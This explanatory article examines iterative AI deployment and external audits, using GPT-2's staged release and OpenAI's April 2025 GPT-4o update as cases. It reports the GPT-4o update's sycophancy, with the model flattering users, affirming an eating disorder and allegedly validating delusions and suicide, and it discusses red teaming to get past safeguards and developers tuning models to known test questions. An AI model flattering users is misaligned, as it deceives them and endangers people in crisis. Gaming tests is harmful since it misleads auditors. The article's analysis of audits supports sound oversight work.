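# Iterative deployment, feedback loops and external audits as safeguards in AI development

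## What iterative deployment, feedback loops and external audits are

Iterative deployment means releasing AI systems in successive steps and using what is learned from each step to fix the next. A feedback loop is the process of detecting a problem in use, correcting it and checking that the correction worked. In an external audit, an outside body with access to non-public information verifies a developer's safety claims and examines the developer's practices. Companies that build the most capable AI systems present some version of all three as protection against unforeseen failures.

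The systems are mostly large language models, programs that learn to predict the next word from large amounts of text and can, as a result, hold conversations, write software and operate other programs. Developers train a model rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and although they test it, they discover much of what it does only once people use it.

Releasing in steps can mean publishing weaker models before stronger ones, over years, or it can mean a staged rollout, in which a developer gives a new version to a small share of users, or to selected users, before everyone else. The earliest step is often internal deployment, in which staff at the company that built a model use it before any release or without one. How much protection a step gives depends on the feedback loop behind it, especially the detection lag, which is the time between a problem starting and the developer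 recognising it. A developer that runs its own loop also decides what counts as a problem and whether to tell anyone, so external audits should provide an independent check on those decisions.

### The staged release of GPT-2

The idea took shape in 2019 at OpenAI, the company that later built ChatGPT. Its researchers had trained GPT-2, a language model that could continue a prompt with a page or so of coherent text. They announced it on 14 February in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). They declined to release the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), because they feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online and automate spam. Instead, they released a version less than a tenth of the size. In May they named the procedure "staged release", meaning the gradual release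 of a family of models, with time after each stage for people to assess the models and the effects of releasing them. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, 2019), OpenAI's longer report on the experiment, also describes the gaps between releases as time to weigh risks and benefits as model size increased.

OpenAI released a version with 355 million parameters in May and one with 774 million in August. With the August release, it announced four outside research partners, who could also study the unreleased full model. Cornell University looked at how readily people believe machine-written text, the Middlebury Institute at use by extremists, the University of Oregon at bias, and the University of Texas at Austin at ways of detecting the output. In an early Cornell result, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for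 real New York Times articles. OpenAI wrote that such results made it more cautious about releasing language models, and that a partner's findings or malicious use of the August version could still change its plan.

In November 2019 OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model. A Cornell survey had given its text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the August version and 6.07 for the May version. The small increase since August was one reason OpenAI went ahead. Middlebury's researchers had shown that extremists could retrain the model to produce propaganda, but OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of actual misuse.

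The GPT-2 release had all the parts of a feedback loop, and OpenAI did use findings from one stage to decide on the next. But it is weak evidence that the method catches serious problems, because none turned up and OpenAI conceded that it could not be aware of every threat. The comparison with the previous stage also has a flaw that matters for later cases. If a developer asks each time only whether the new model is much riskier than the last one, many small increases in risk can add up to a large one that the developer never considered as a whole. The pause also gained only limited time, since by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

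### The argument and its conditions

In June 2020, OpenAI changed how it released its models. It kept GPT-3 on its own computers and let customers send text to it through an API (a programming interface), at first in a private beta. The company could now review what customers planned to do, limit how much they used the model, and cut them off. In 2023, OpenAI made this practice an explicit principle in the essay *Planning for AGI and Beyond*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, was its term for AI systems generally smarter than humans.) OpenAI wrote that the best way to handle the difficulties of deployment was a "tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration". It added that efforts like its own should submit to independent audits before releasing new systems, that independent review might at some point have to come before training starts, and that the public needed standards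 for when a developer should stop a training run or pull a model from use.

The argument begins with the claim that real use reveals what tests miss. The best early support is in OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022). The company had prepared for political influence operations, and had capped the length of generated text because earlier influence campaigns relied on people writing long pieces by hand. It then caught hundreds of actors misusing GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. In a pilot study, the length cap had little effect on violations. OpenAI also reported that existing academic benchmarks often failed to reflect the risks it saw in practice. This is a developer's own account, without published counts, but it is specific and shows where the company's forecasts fell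 short.

OpenAI also argued that a gradual transition gives people, policymakers and institutions time to understand the technology, adapt the economy and write rules while the stakes are relatively low. It gave no measurements to support this argument, but reasoned that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong so far, which made it hard to plan without experience.

In the last step, developers apply what they learned from each release to the next. OpenAI argued that deploying less powerful versions first reduces the number of situations in which humanity has only "one shot to get it right". The case for iterative deployment as a safeguard for future systems depends on this step, which assumes that those systems will fail in ways that resemble the failures of current ones.

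The argument holds only if the harm meets several conditions, one of which is that somebody can see it. A user who gets gibberish complains. But a user who gets a plausible but wrong medical answer may never find out, and a user who is planning a crime has good reason to keep quiet. OpenAI ended its 2022 account by asking what kinds of incidents it might still be failing to detect.

For iterative deployment to work, the harm also has to start small. A private beta limits the damage from a fault that does a little harm to each person it affects, but it helps much less if one user in the beta could use a capability to hurt thousands of people.

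The developer also has to be able to undo the release, which depends more on how the model is released than on how quickly. A company can switch off or replace a model behind an API, but it cannot recall one whose weights (in effect, its parameters) anyone could download, as was true after every stage of the GPT-2 release. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* (2025), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made this distinction between open and closed iterative deployment, and thought that a developer could responsibly be far more aggressive with the closed kind.

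Finally, someone has to act on the feedback, if necessary by stopping. Mowshowitz supported iterative deployment when he wrote, but considered it great only if developers use it partly to work out when to stop. In its 2023 essay, OpenAI promised to change its plans significantly if the balance between the upsides and downsides of deployment shifted, but it didn't say how it would measure that balance or set a threshold.

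### Objections from Soares and Brundage

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, shared a draft of the 2023 essay with Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risk of human extinction from AI. In his comments, Soares welcomed the professed caution but rejected the main inference. He argued that continuously deploying weak systems does not help with problems that allow only one attempt, because those arise when a system first becomes powerful enough that a failure cannot be repaired. He expected AI capabilities to change sharply and thought a company's release schedule would hardly smooth out those changes. In his view, developers could also learn by studying the inner workings of systems they already had, without pushing capabilities further. He found the promise to change course too vague to interpret, and suspected that the argument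 was a rationalisation for continuing to do enjoyable work.

Two years later, OpenAI restated its position in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) and made explicit the assumption Soares had disputed. The company wrote that it had once expected AGI to arrive in a discontinuous jump, for which developers could prepare only by treating present systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". It now described its handling of GPT-2 that way. It had since come to see the first AGI as one point in a continuous series of increasingly useful systems, in which developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one. OpenAI gave three reasons for iterative deployment: to better understand safety and misuse, to give society time to adapt, and to get the benefits to people.

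In the restatement, OpenAI also acknowledged that lessons from earlier models are useful but not definitive for later ones. It said that if risks become unacceptable, it might deploy a model only in constrained environments, restrict it to trusted users, or release tools the AI developed instead of the AI itself.

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who had helped write both the GPT-2 announcement and the 2022 account of misuse, objected to the company's version of this history. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports his insistence that OpenAI released GPT-2 incrementally and shared lessons at each step, so the release was an early case of iterative deployment and owed nothing to a belief in sudden jumps. The record of the four stages supports his account. He argued that by presenting its earlier caution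 as a mistake, the company was shifting the burden of proof, so that anyone with a concern would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger and the default would be to keep releasing models. Mowshowitz similarly argued that the fears about GPT-2 look silly in hindsight, but that the purpose of releasing it in stages was to test whether they were justified while OpenAI could still stop.

MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* (2025), which gives its author's views and does not speak for the whole institute, also discusses the burden of proof. The author pointed out that continuous progress means progress that follows the existing trend, which can still be extremely fast. OpenAI itself expected a world more different from today's than today's is from the 1500s, with the transformation starting within a few years. The author concluded that if a company thinks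 its product could cause human extinction, the company has to show that it will not.

Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases very often and changes little each time. He doubted that OpenAI's successive systems differ so little, a question that evidence can help settle. The feedback loop can work as OpenAI claims for ordinary faults in a product that changes slightly from month to month. But if a failure first appears in a much more capable system and does lasting damage at once, Soares's objection stands, however many minor faults the company has already corrected. Brundage's complaint applies in both situations, because it concerns what a company does before it knows which one it is in.

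### A rare fault in numbers

Even in the ordinary case, testing before release can easily miss a rare fault. Suppose a new version of a chatbot has a fault that appears at random in 1 of 100,000 conversations, and the developer tests it on 10,000 conversations before release. The chance that one conversation shows no fault is 0.99999, so the chance that all 10,000 show none is 0.99999^10,000, or about 90.5%. The test therefore has about a 9.5% chance of finding the fault.

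If a fault occurs with frequency *p*, the probability that it appears at least once in a test of *n* conversations is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For that probability to reach 95%, *n* has to be about 3/*p*, which here means about 300,000 conversations. A person or an automated check then has to recognise the fault in the one or few conversations that contain it. By the same rule, if 10,000 test conversations show no fault, the developer can say with 95% confidence only that the fault occurs in fewer than about 3 of every 10,000.

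Now let the chatbot handle a billion conversations a day. A staged rollout to 1% of them covers 10 million conversations and produces 100 cases of the fault a day. A full release produces 10,000. Each day of detection lag adds the same number again:

| Detection lag | Cases during a 1% rollout | Cases after a full release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 100 | 10,000 |
| 7 days | 700 | 70,000 |
| 30 days | 3,000 | 300,000 |

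The small rollout covers more conversations on its first day than any plausible test before release, which is the main numerical argument for iterative deployment. But a small rollout also produces fewer user reports per day. Suppose 1 in 100 affected users reports the fault, and staff recognise a pattern after ten reports. They then need 1,000 cases, whatever the size of the rollout. The 1% rollout takes ten days to produce that many, while the full release takes less than two and a half hours.

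If diagnosis and repair then take five more days, the small rollout adds 500 cases and the full release adds 50,000. A staged rollout therefore limits harm mostly while people do the slow work of diagnosing and fixing the fault, and only if the small stage lasts long enough. A developer that widens the release after two days has only two reports, sees no pattern, and exposes everyone to the fault.

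Real faults usually cluster, for example in long conversations, in one language, or after an unusual request. A test set that contains no such conversations will miss these faults, however large the set is. Clustering can also help testers. A tester who works out which kind of conversation triggers a fault, and raises its frequency to 1 in 100 by testing those conversations, needs only about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of finding it.

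### Evaluation, red teaming and audit

That kind of deliberate search is called red teaming. Testers try to make a system fail so they can find its weaknesses. An evaluation, as most developers use the term, is a structured test of what a model can do or how it tends to behave, such as measuring the share of a fixed set of dangerous requests that it refuses. In an audit, auditors check whether a developer's claims are true and whether its practices meet a standard. They may use evaluations and red teaming to do this.

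Suppose a developer says that its chatbot refuses to help with cyberattacks and that a safety committee approved the release. An evaluation measures how often the chatbot refuses. A red team looks for wordings that get past the chatbot's safeguards (the refusals, filters and account monitoring that limit harmful use). An auditor checks whether the published refusal rate is correct, whether the tested version is the one customers use, and whether the committee saw the results before approving the release. The developer's own staff can do the evaluation and red teaming, but someone outside the company has to do the audit.

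Outsiders also do much work that falls short of an audit. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by an industry body of AI developers, sorts this work by purpose. Outsiders can confirm a developer's own tests, by repeating them or by checking whether the conclusions follow from the results. They can test the same safety claims with their own methods, including red teaming. They can also provide expertise the developer lacks, such as in biology. The Forum acknowledges that red teaming results depend heavily on the testers' skill, and that the most dangerous attacks may emerge only after deployment, when many different adversaries try the system.

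The fullest definition of an audit comes from *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a paper that Brundage led after leaving OpenAI. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of developers' claims about safety and security, together with evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards. Both rely on "deep, secure access to non-public information". "Frontier" here means general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the most capable ones. Brundage and colleagues say that auditing in this full sense did not yet exist in December 2025. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI systems and would gain from more demand for audits, so their recommendations should be read with some care, though this matters less for their definitions.

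### How an external audit proceeds

An audit starts with the auditor and the company agreeing on its scope, which is the set of claims, systems and risks it will cover. If the scope is narrow, a favourable result can be nearly worthless, however good the tests are. Brundage and colleagues want auditors, taken together, to cover misuse, unintended system behaviour, information security, and harms from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence. They also want auditors to examine the whole organisation, including its internal deployment and how it makes safety decisions, because a company can be careless even when one of its models has been tested well.

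Next comes access to the model and to the company. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, borrowed the basic distinctions from software testing and added a category for information about how a company built and deployed its system:

| Access | What the outsider gets | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for inputs of the outsider's choice | Test sets, attacks written by hand |
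| Grey-box | Some internal information as well, such as the probabilities behind each word | Attacks that use those probabilities as a guide |
| White-box | The full internals, including weights and the intermediate values the model computes | Automated attacks, study of internal mechanisms, retraining |
| Outside-the-box | Documents, code, training data, results of internal tests | Review of methods and data, better-aimed tests |

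Definitions of white-box and grey-box access vary in some details. Brundage and colleagues count training data as part of white-box access. They say grey-box access can include the chain of thought, which is the intermediate reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts.

Black-box access gives auditors direct evidence of how the actual system behaves, which is why *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on evidence in AI auditing, treats it as the minimum any audit needs. But an outsider can try only a tiny part of all possible inputs (see the arithmetic above) and has to guess which ones matter. Casper and colleagues add that an outsider who sees only outputs cannot tell whether the model itself refused a request or a separate filter caught it, and that a developer who knows the test questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying flaw.

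An auditor with white-box access, meaning access to the model's internals, can compute and apply changes to an input that would push the model towards a forbidden answer, without waiting for a rare failure to turn up. The auditor can also retrain the model slightly, which can bring out dangerous abilities that its safety training had only hidden. Companies worry, with some reason, that this much access exposes their most valuable property to theft. Casper and colleagues therefore describe an arrangement in which auditors can run any procedure on the model but cannot copy its weights.

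A company can also give auditors its incident reports, risk assessments and meeting minutes, and let them interview staff. Brundage and colleagues suggest having auditors read the most sensitive material on the company's premises or on monitored devices, under confidentiality agreements.

The auditor then runs tests, which can include repeating the company's own evaluations, running new ones, red teaming, and comparing written policy with what staff did. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures and to work in test environments the company cannot watch, since a company that sees the tests can prepare for them. Auditors may need a version of the model without its safeguards to find out how bad the worst case could be.

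An audit report should state the scope, the conclusions, the reasoning behind them, the conditions under which they remain valid, and recommendations. It should also state how much confidence a reader can place in the result, for which Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels. A careful conclusion claims no more than the evidence supports. In one of their examples, paraphrased here, auditors tested a system through an API for three weeks and found no evidence that it can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. This finding does not establish that the system cannot do so.

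The company reviews the draft before publication. It has a legitimate interest in correcting factual errors and protecting secrets, but also a temptation to soften the findings. Brundage and colleagues propose giving companies a structured chance to correct facts but no influence over conclusions. The board, executives and sometimes a regulator then receive the full report, and the public gets a summary or a redacted version.

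Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an engagement of several weeks to a few months would cost $300,000 to $600,000. A deeper one, lasting many months, might cost $1 million or more.

Practice at the end of 2025 fell short of this outline. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators had only black-box access, often no more than any customer has. Evaluators worked under confidential contracts, and developers could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any work that drew on non-public information. System cards, in which developers report the tests and known risks of a released model, sometimes mentioned outside testers without naming them. Most assessments also covered a system at a single point in time, while its developers kept changing it, and Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days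 or weeks.

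## GPT-4o in ChatGPT: a flattering update and users in crisis

OpenAI updates the model behind ChatGPT far more often than it announces a new one. It introduced GPT-4o in May 2024 and released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness within a year. One of these updates, in late April 2025, made GPT-4o agree with users so readily that OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

Researchers call this fault sycophancy, meaning that a model takes the user's side even when the user is wrong or about to do something harmful. OpenAI found that the April version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

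The conditions for iterative deployment were nearly ideal because the change was small, OpenAI could undo it, and hundreds of millions of people could notice it. But families have since alleged that ChatGPT was also doing much more serious harm to a small number of people in mental distress, both before the April update and after OpenAI withdrew it, and that problem took far longer to surface.

### How user ratings became a training signal

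OpenAI published two post-mortems on the update. The fuller one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how the company trains each new version. Staff start with a model that has already learned to predict text and train it further on examples of ideal responses. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. The signals assess whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave), and whether users like it. The weight OpenAI gives each signal shapes the model's eventual behaviour.

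For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. This data is useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to reward agreement. At the same time, the company changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of a user's earlier conversations, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

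An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose that training scores each response as (1 − *w*) × quality + *w* × approval, where *w* is the weight of user ratings. A frank response gets 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. When *w* is 0.1, the frank response scores higher, by 0.77 to 0.63. When *w* is 0.4, the flattering one does, by 0.72 to 0.68, and the order flips at one third. If *w* starts at 0.1, three changes that each add 0.12 would leave the frank response ahead when tested one at a time, but would put the flattering one ahead when combined. OpenAI published no weights, and its changes need not all have worked this way, but the example shows why testing each part separately gives limited assurance about the whole.

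### What the checks before release showed

OpenAI then ran its usual checks on the combined model. One was an A/B test, in which the company gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of users on the old one.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, on prepared test sets | Generally good |
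| Safety evaluations | Mainly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | Nothing that stopped the launch |
| Expert testers | How the model feels to experienced staff who talk with it at length | Some found it slightly off, mostly in tone and style |
| A/B test | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences, patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

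OpenAI's launch process included no test for sycophancy, although the Model Spec discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. The company's researchers were also studying emotional reliance on the model, but that work was not yet part of the launch process. Evaluations of other misbehaviour, such as deception, were mostly used to track progress, and a bad result would not normally have blocked a release.

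The A/B test was also weak because OpenAI counted thumbs-up ratings as evidence that the model was good after training it partly to earn them. If flattery raises ratings, it raises them in the test as well as in training, so a good result could not rule out the flattery that the new training signal had encouraged.

The remaining warning was that some of OpenAI's expert testers felt something was off. The company had to decide whether this was reason enough to hold back an update with good test results. It launched the update, and later called this "the wrong call". The testers had not identified the problem, so the right decision was harder to see at the time than it is in hindsight. Still, OpenAI had set up the testers' conversations with the model specifically to catch what automated tests and A/B tests might miss, and then gave more weight to those tests.

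Outsiders had little part in any of this. OpenAI uses external red teams for its most advanced models and for risky new kinds of product, and it describes its safety testing in system cards for big launches. It expected the April update to be subtle and did not announce it in advance. It later conceded that its release notes had said too little about the changes. Users, many of whom consulted the chatbot every day, therefore had no particular reason to expect it to behave differently.

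### From release to withdrawal

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. Users soon complained and posted examples, some comic and others worrying. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, recounts a case reported by Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated going hungry, which ChatGPT supplied. In a blog entry of 30 April, the software developer Simon Willison called the fault a big story and said several journalists had already contacted him about it. Willison (2025) also found OpenAI's first explanation relatively thin.

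OpenAI watched early usage and user feedback for two days, and by Sunday 27 April it could see that something was wrong. Late that night staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with each conversation, which mitigated much of the effect. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI thus took about three days from the start of the rollout to detect the problem and about five to finish withdrawing the update.

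That is fast, and it supports OpenAI's claim that real use reveals what tests miss. But the speed depended on the kind of fault. Excessive flattery appeared in ordinary conversations, anyone could recognise it, and a screenshot could prove it. The staged rollout did not help, because the results from the small A/B test group were falsely reassuring and OpenAI then extended the update to everyone in about a day. The lag was longer if counted from the start of the A/B test, when users first met the new behaviour, but OpenAI did not say when that test began. Nor did it estimate how many of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users had acted on bad advice in the meantime.

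### The promised changes and newer models

In the first post-mortem, published that week, the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* includes promises to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, to train and instruct the model explicitly against sycophancy, to let more users test versions before release, and to offer a choice of personalities. The fuller account of 2 May concentrated on the launch process. OpenAI would now:

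- treat behaviour problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even on qualitative evidence and even when A/B tests look good
- add sycophancy tests to the launch process and improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests
- give more weight to spot checks by people who talk with the model
- in some cases, let volunteers try a version in an "alpha" phase before launch
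- announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations.

The promise to block launches based on qualitative evidence addresses the cause of the April decision. It is also the hardest promise for outsiders to check, because there is usually no public record of a launch that a company cancels internally.

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and claimed significant progress over GPT-4o in reducing sycophancy and avoiding emotional reliance. In OpenAI's own tests from that October, the August version of GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted in only 50% of difficult conversations with people who showed signs of emotional reliance. The figure was 27% for conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, where one requirement is that the model should not affirm delusions. An updated GPT-5 scored 97% and 92% on the same tests. OpenAI had chosen these conversations because models were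 likely to fail on them, so the scores do not describe everyday use. They also do not measure ordinary flattery. GPT-5 may well have flattered people less than GPT-4o did, but a model can flatter people less and still go along with a frightened person's false beliefs.

### How the harm to people in distress came to light

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, as Malik reported in *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*. He died thirteen days before the flattering update began to reach users, so the update could not have contributed to his death. OpenAI could not have removed whatever part ChatGPT played by returning to the version it used before the update.

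Before any family sued OpenAI, Kashmir Hill reported in the New York Times on people who had become delusional while talking to ChatGPT. Her article prompted Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (July 2025), which compared OpenAI's public statements about sycophancy with its actions.

On 26 August, Adam's parents sued OpenAI. It was the first suit of its kind against the company, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). A family had brought a similar suit against another chatbot company, Character.AI, the previous autumn, so developers had a public warning about this kind of harm months before Adam died.

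Adam's parents allege that ChatGPT isolated him from the people close to him and became his "suicide coach". Fortune (2025) reported that Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and the chatbot 1,275 times, and that OpenAI's systems classed 377 messages as self-harm content. No court has tested these allegations. If the figure of 377 is right, OpenAI's software detected the self-harm content while the conversations were still going on, and the weakness was in what happened after a message was flagged.

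More families sued, and by mid-November 2025 lawyers had asked a California court to handle eight cases together. Five concerned the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Other plaintiffs blame ChatGPT for violence. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker in Connecticut, killed his mother and then himself. Lawyers for both estates allege that the chatbot confirmed his belief that she was spying on him.

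State governments also sued OpenAI in 2026. Florida did so in June, and the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, summarise the main charge as a consumer-protection claim that the company told the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not. The states also accuse OpenAI of failing to discourage suicide, encouraging delusions, and using sycophancy and imitated emotion to make people dependent. The eight states that sued in October share the same lawyers, and long passages of their complaints are identical, so their suits are not eight separate findings. The complaints also draw partly on what whistleblowers and OpenAI had already made public.

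### OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis

OpenAI announced changes as the cases accumulated. On the day the Raines sued, it promised better safeguards for long conversations and easier access to emergency services. In September it said it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to models that reason longer before answering and that follow safety rules more consistently in its tests. It also introduced parental controls that month.

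On 27 October the company put numbers on the problem in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Staff had written detailed guides to what counts as a sign of crisis and what a good response looks like, and outside clinicians had reviewed the definitions. The company then estimated how often such signs appeared in real conversations, and how often the model's responses fell short of the guides:

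| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users with signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Share of messages with signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Estimated fall in poor responses in real use, compared with the August GPT-5 | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in poor responses to difficult cases as judged by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |
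| Automated score on difficult cases, August GPT-5 → updated GPT-5 | 27% → 92% | 77% → 91% | 50% → 97% |

The suicide figure for users counts those whose conversations contain explicit indicators of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. The categories overlap, so the rows cannot be added up. The Decoder calculated that, with about 800 million weekly users, 0.07% is about 560,000 people a week and 0.15% is 1.2 million. Many of these people, who show signs of a crisis, would have been in crisis without ChatGPT, and the estimates don't show how many the chatbot made worse or helped.

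The estimates are also fragile, because a small change in a detector's error rate can move them more than a real change among users. If 0.15% of a million users are at risk, that is 1,500 people. A detector that finds 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else will flag 1,350 people correctly and about 5,000 by mistake, for a raw rate of 0.63%. If it wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others, the raw rate falls to about 0.23%. OpenAI described its figures as initial and warned that they might change materially.

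The claimed improvement of 65 to 80% is harder to interpret than it looks in the table, because OpenAI did not publish the underlying rates of poor responses in real use. A drop from 10% to 3.5% and a drop from 1% to 0.35% are both reductions of 65%, but among 1.2 million people a week, the first would leave ten times as many badly served.

The clinicians' judgments are the better evidence because they do not depend on an automated grader. Psychiatrists and psychologists compared more than 1,800 responses to deliberately difficult cases and found 39 to 52% fewer undesired responses from the newer model than from GPT-4o. They agreed in 71 to 77% of ratings, which OpenAI called fair. OpenAI had recruited them through its own network and decided what counted as desired behaviour. The improvement is probably real, because all three kinds of measurement show it, but the only figures for its size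 come from OpenAI.

With the October announcement, OpenAI also added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard safety tests for future models. Nearly six months earlier, it had admitted in its second post-mortem that its research on emotional reliance was not part of the launch process.

### Why ratings and short tests miss rare harm in long conversations

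The arithmetic of rare faults in section one explains part of the delay, but harm to a small group also barely changes an average. In an A/B test with 100,000 users, suppose 0.15%, or 150 people, are at risk. If the new version turned all 150 from satisfied to dissatisfied and raised satisfaction among everyone else by one percentage point, average satisfaction would still rise by about 0.85 points, and the update would look successful to the company.

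In reality, many of the 150 would not be counted as dissatisfied. Someone who believes that his neighbours are spying on him may be grateful to a chatbot that agrees. He rates each response by how it feels at the time, and the damage may come weeks later. A user who dies gives no rating. OpenAI sees text and clicks, but it usually cannot see what happens to the person afterwards.

Short tests also fail because single questions leave out what a user said earlier. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) explains that a request can look ordinary on its own but mean something quite different after earlier signs of distress. A question about the effects of a medicine is routine from most people, but alarming from someone who talked about wanting to die an hour before, or in another conversation the previous week. When a user started a new conversation,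 the model could not see that history either.

Longer conversations also give a model more chances to go wrong. If a model responds well 99.5% of the time and its lapses are independent, it has about a 37% chance of getting through 200 responses without a lapse. Real lapses are not independent, because the model reads the earlier conversation before each response and may continue in the direction it has already taken. This can make long conversations worse than the calculation implies.

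OpenAI responded in May 2026 by training the model to use warning signs from earlier in a conversation and to carry some of them over to later ones. A separate model writes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier signs of danger, which OpenAI keeps for a limited time and uses only when there is a serious safety concern. In OpenAI's internal tests of long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. Across separate conversations, the figures for the current default model were 39% and 52% respectively.

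If safe responses rose by 50%, whether relative to the old rate or in percentage points, the earlier model responded safely in at most two-thirds of those tests. Yet in October 2025 OpenAI had reported that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations, on a test it also described as challenging. The two test sets evidently differed, and the later one exposed failures that the earlier one had largely missed. OpenAI seems to have improved both its product and its measurements, but a high score on the first set was weak evidence that the problem was under control.

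### OpenAI's defence and the state of the litigation

In its November 2025 court response to the Raine suit, OpenAI argued that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had described recurring suicidal thoughts from years before he used it, and that his full chats show ChatGPT did not cause his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* quotes the filing, which also attributed the harm, to the extent that anything caused it, to his "misuse" and "unauthorized use" of the product.

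OpenAI offered its sympathy to the family in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) and objected that the complaint contained selective portions of chats that needed more context. It had given the transcripts to the court under seal. Three months later, in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), it asked readers to reserve judgment until the facts emerged in court.

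That is a fair request, since an initial complaint gives only one side's account. The competing counts do not settle much either, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline 100 times and still make a person's situation worse in between. Deciding whether this one did requires reading the conversations in order, along with evidence about the rest of Adam's life.

A California court combined twelve cases in February 2026, and in August Judge Ethan Schulman of the San Francisco Superior Court approved the team of lawyers leading the plaintiffs' side. Microsoft is a defendant alongside OpenAI, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By 1 December the group had grown to 33 suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A federal judge ruled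 in April that the suit by Soelberg's estate could proceed alongside the one over his mother's death. The dispute was over whether the two suits duplicated each other, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, so the ruling did not address whether ChatGPT was to blame. All of these decisions concern procedure. At the start of December the families were still waiting for an answer to the question raised in KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

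OpenAI's liability depends largely on whether ChatGPT is legally a product, because makers of defective products can be liable under stricter rules than providers of services. OpenAI has called ChatGPT a "software based service" in its filings. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) explains that in the case against Character.AI, a court treated the chatbot as a product because the family's claims concerned specific design features. The families suing OpenAI likewise describe sycophancy as a design defect, and they also allege negligence.

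One of the complaints is directed at iterative deployment itself. Tech Justice Law Project, an advocacy group that represents several plaintiffs, alleges that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o to market and followed a strategy of releasing powerful products to the public and "learning from what happens". OpenAI's own essays describe a similar approach as a safety method. The dispute is over how much a company must test a product before release, and who bears the harm from problems discovered afterward.

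### Three days and six months

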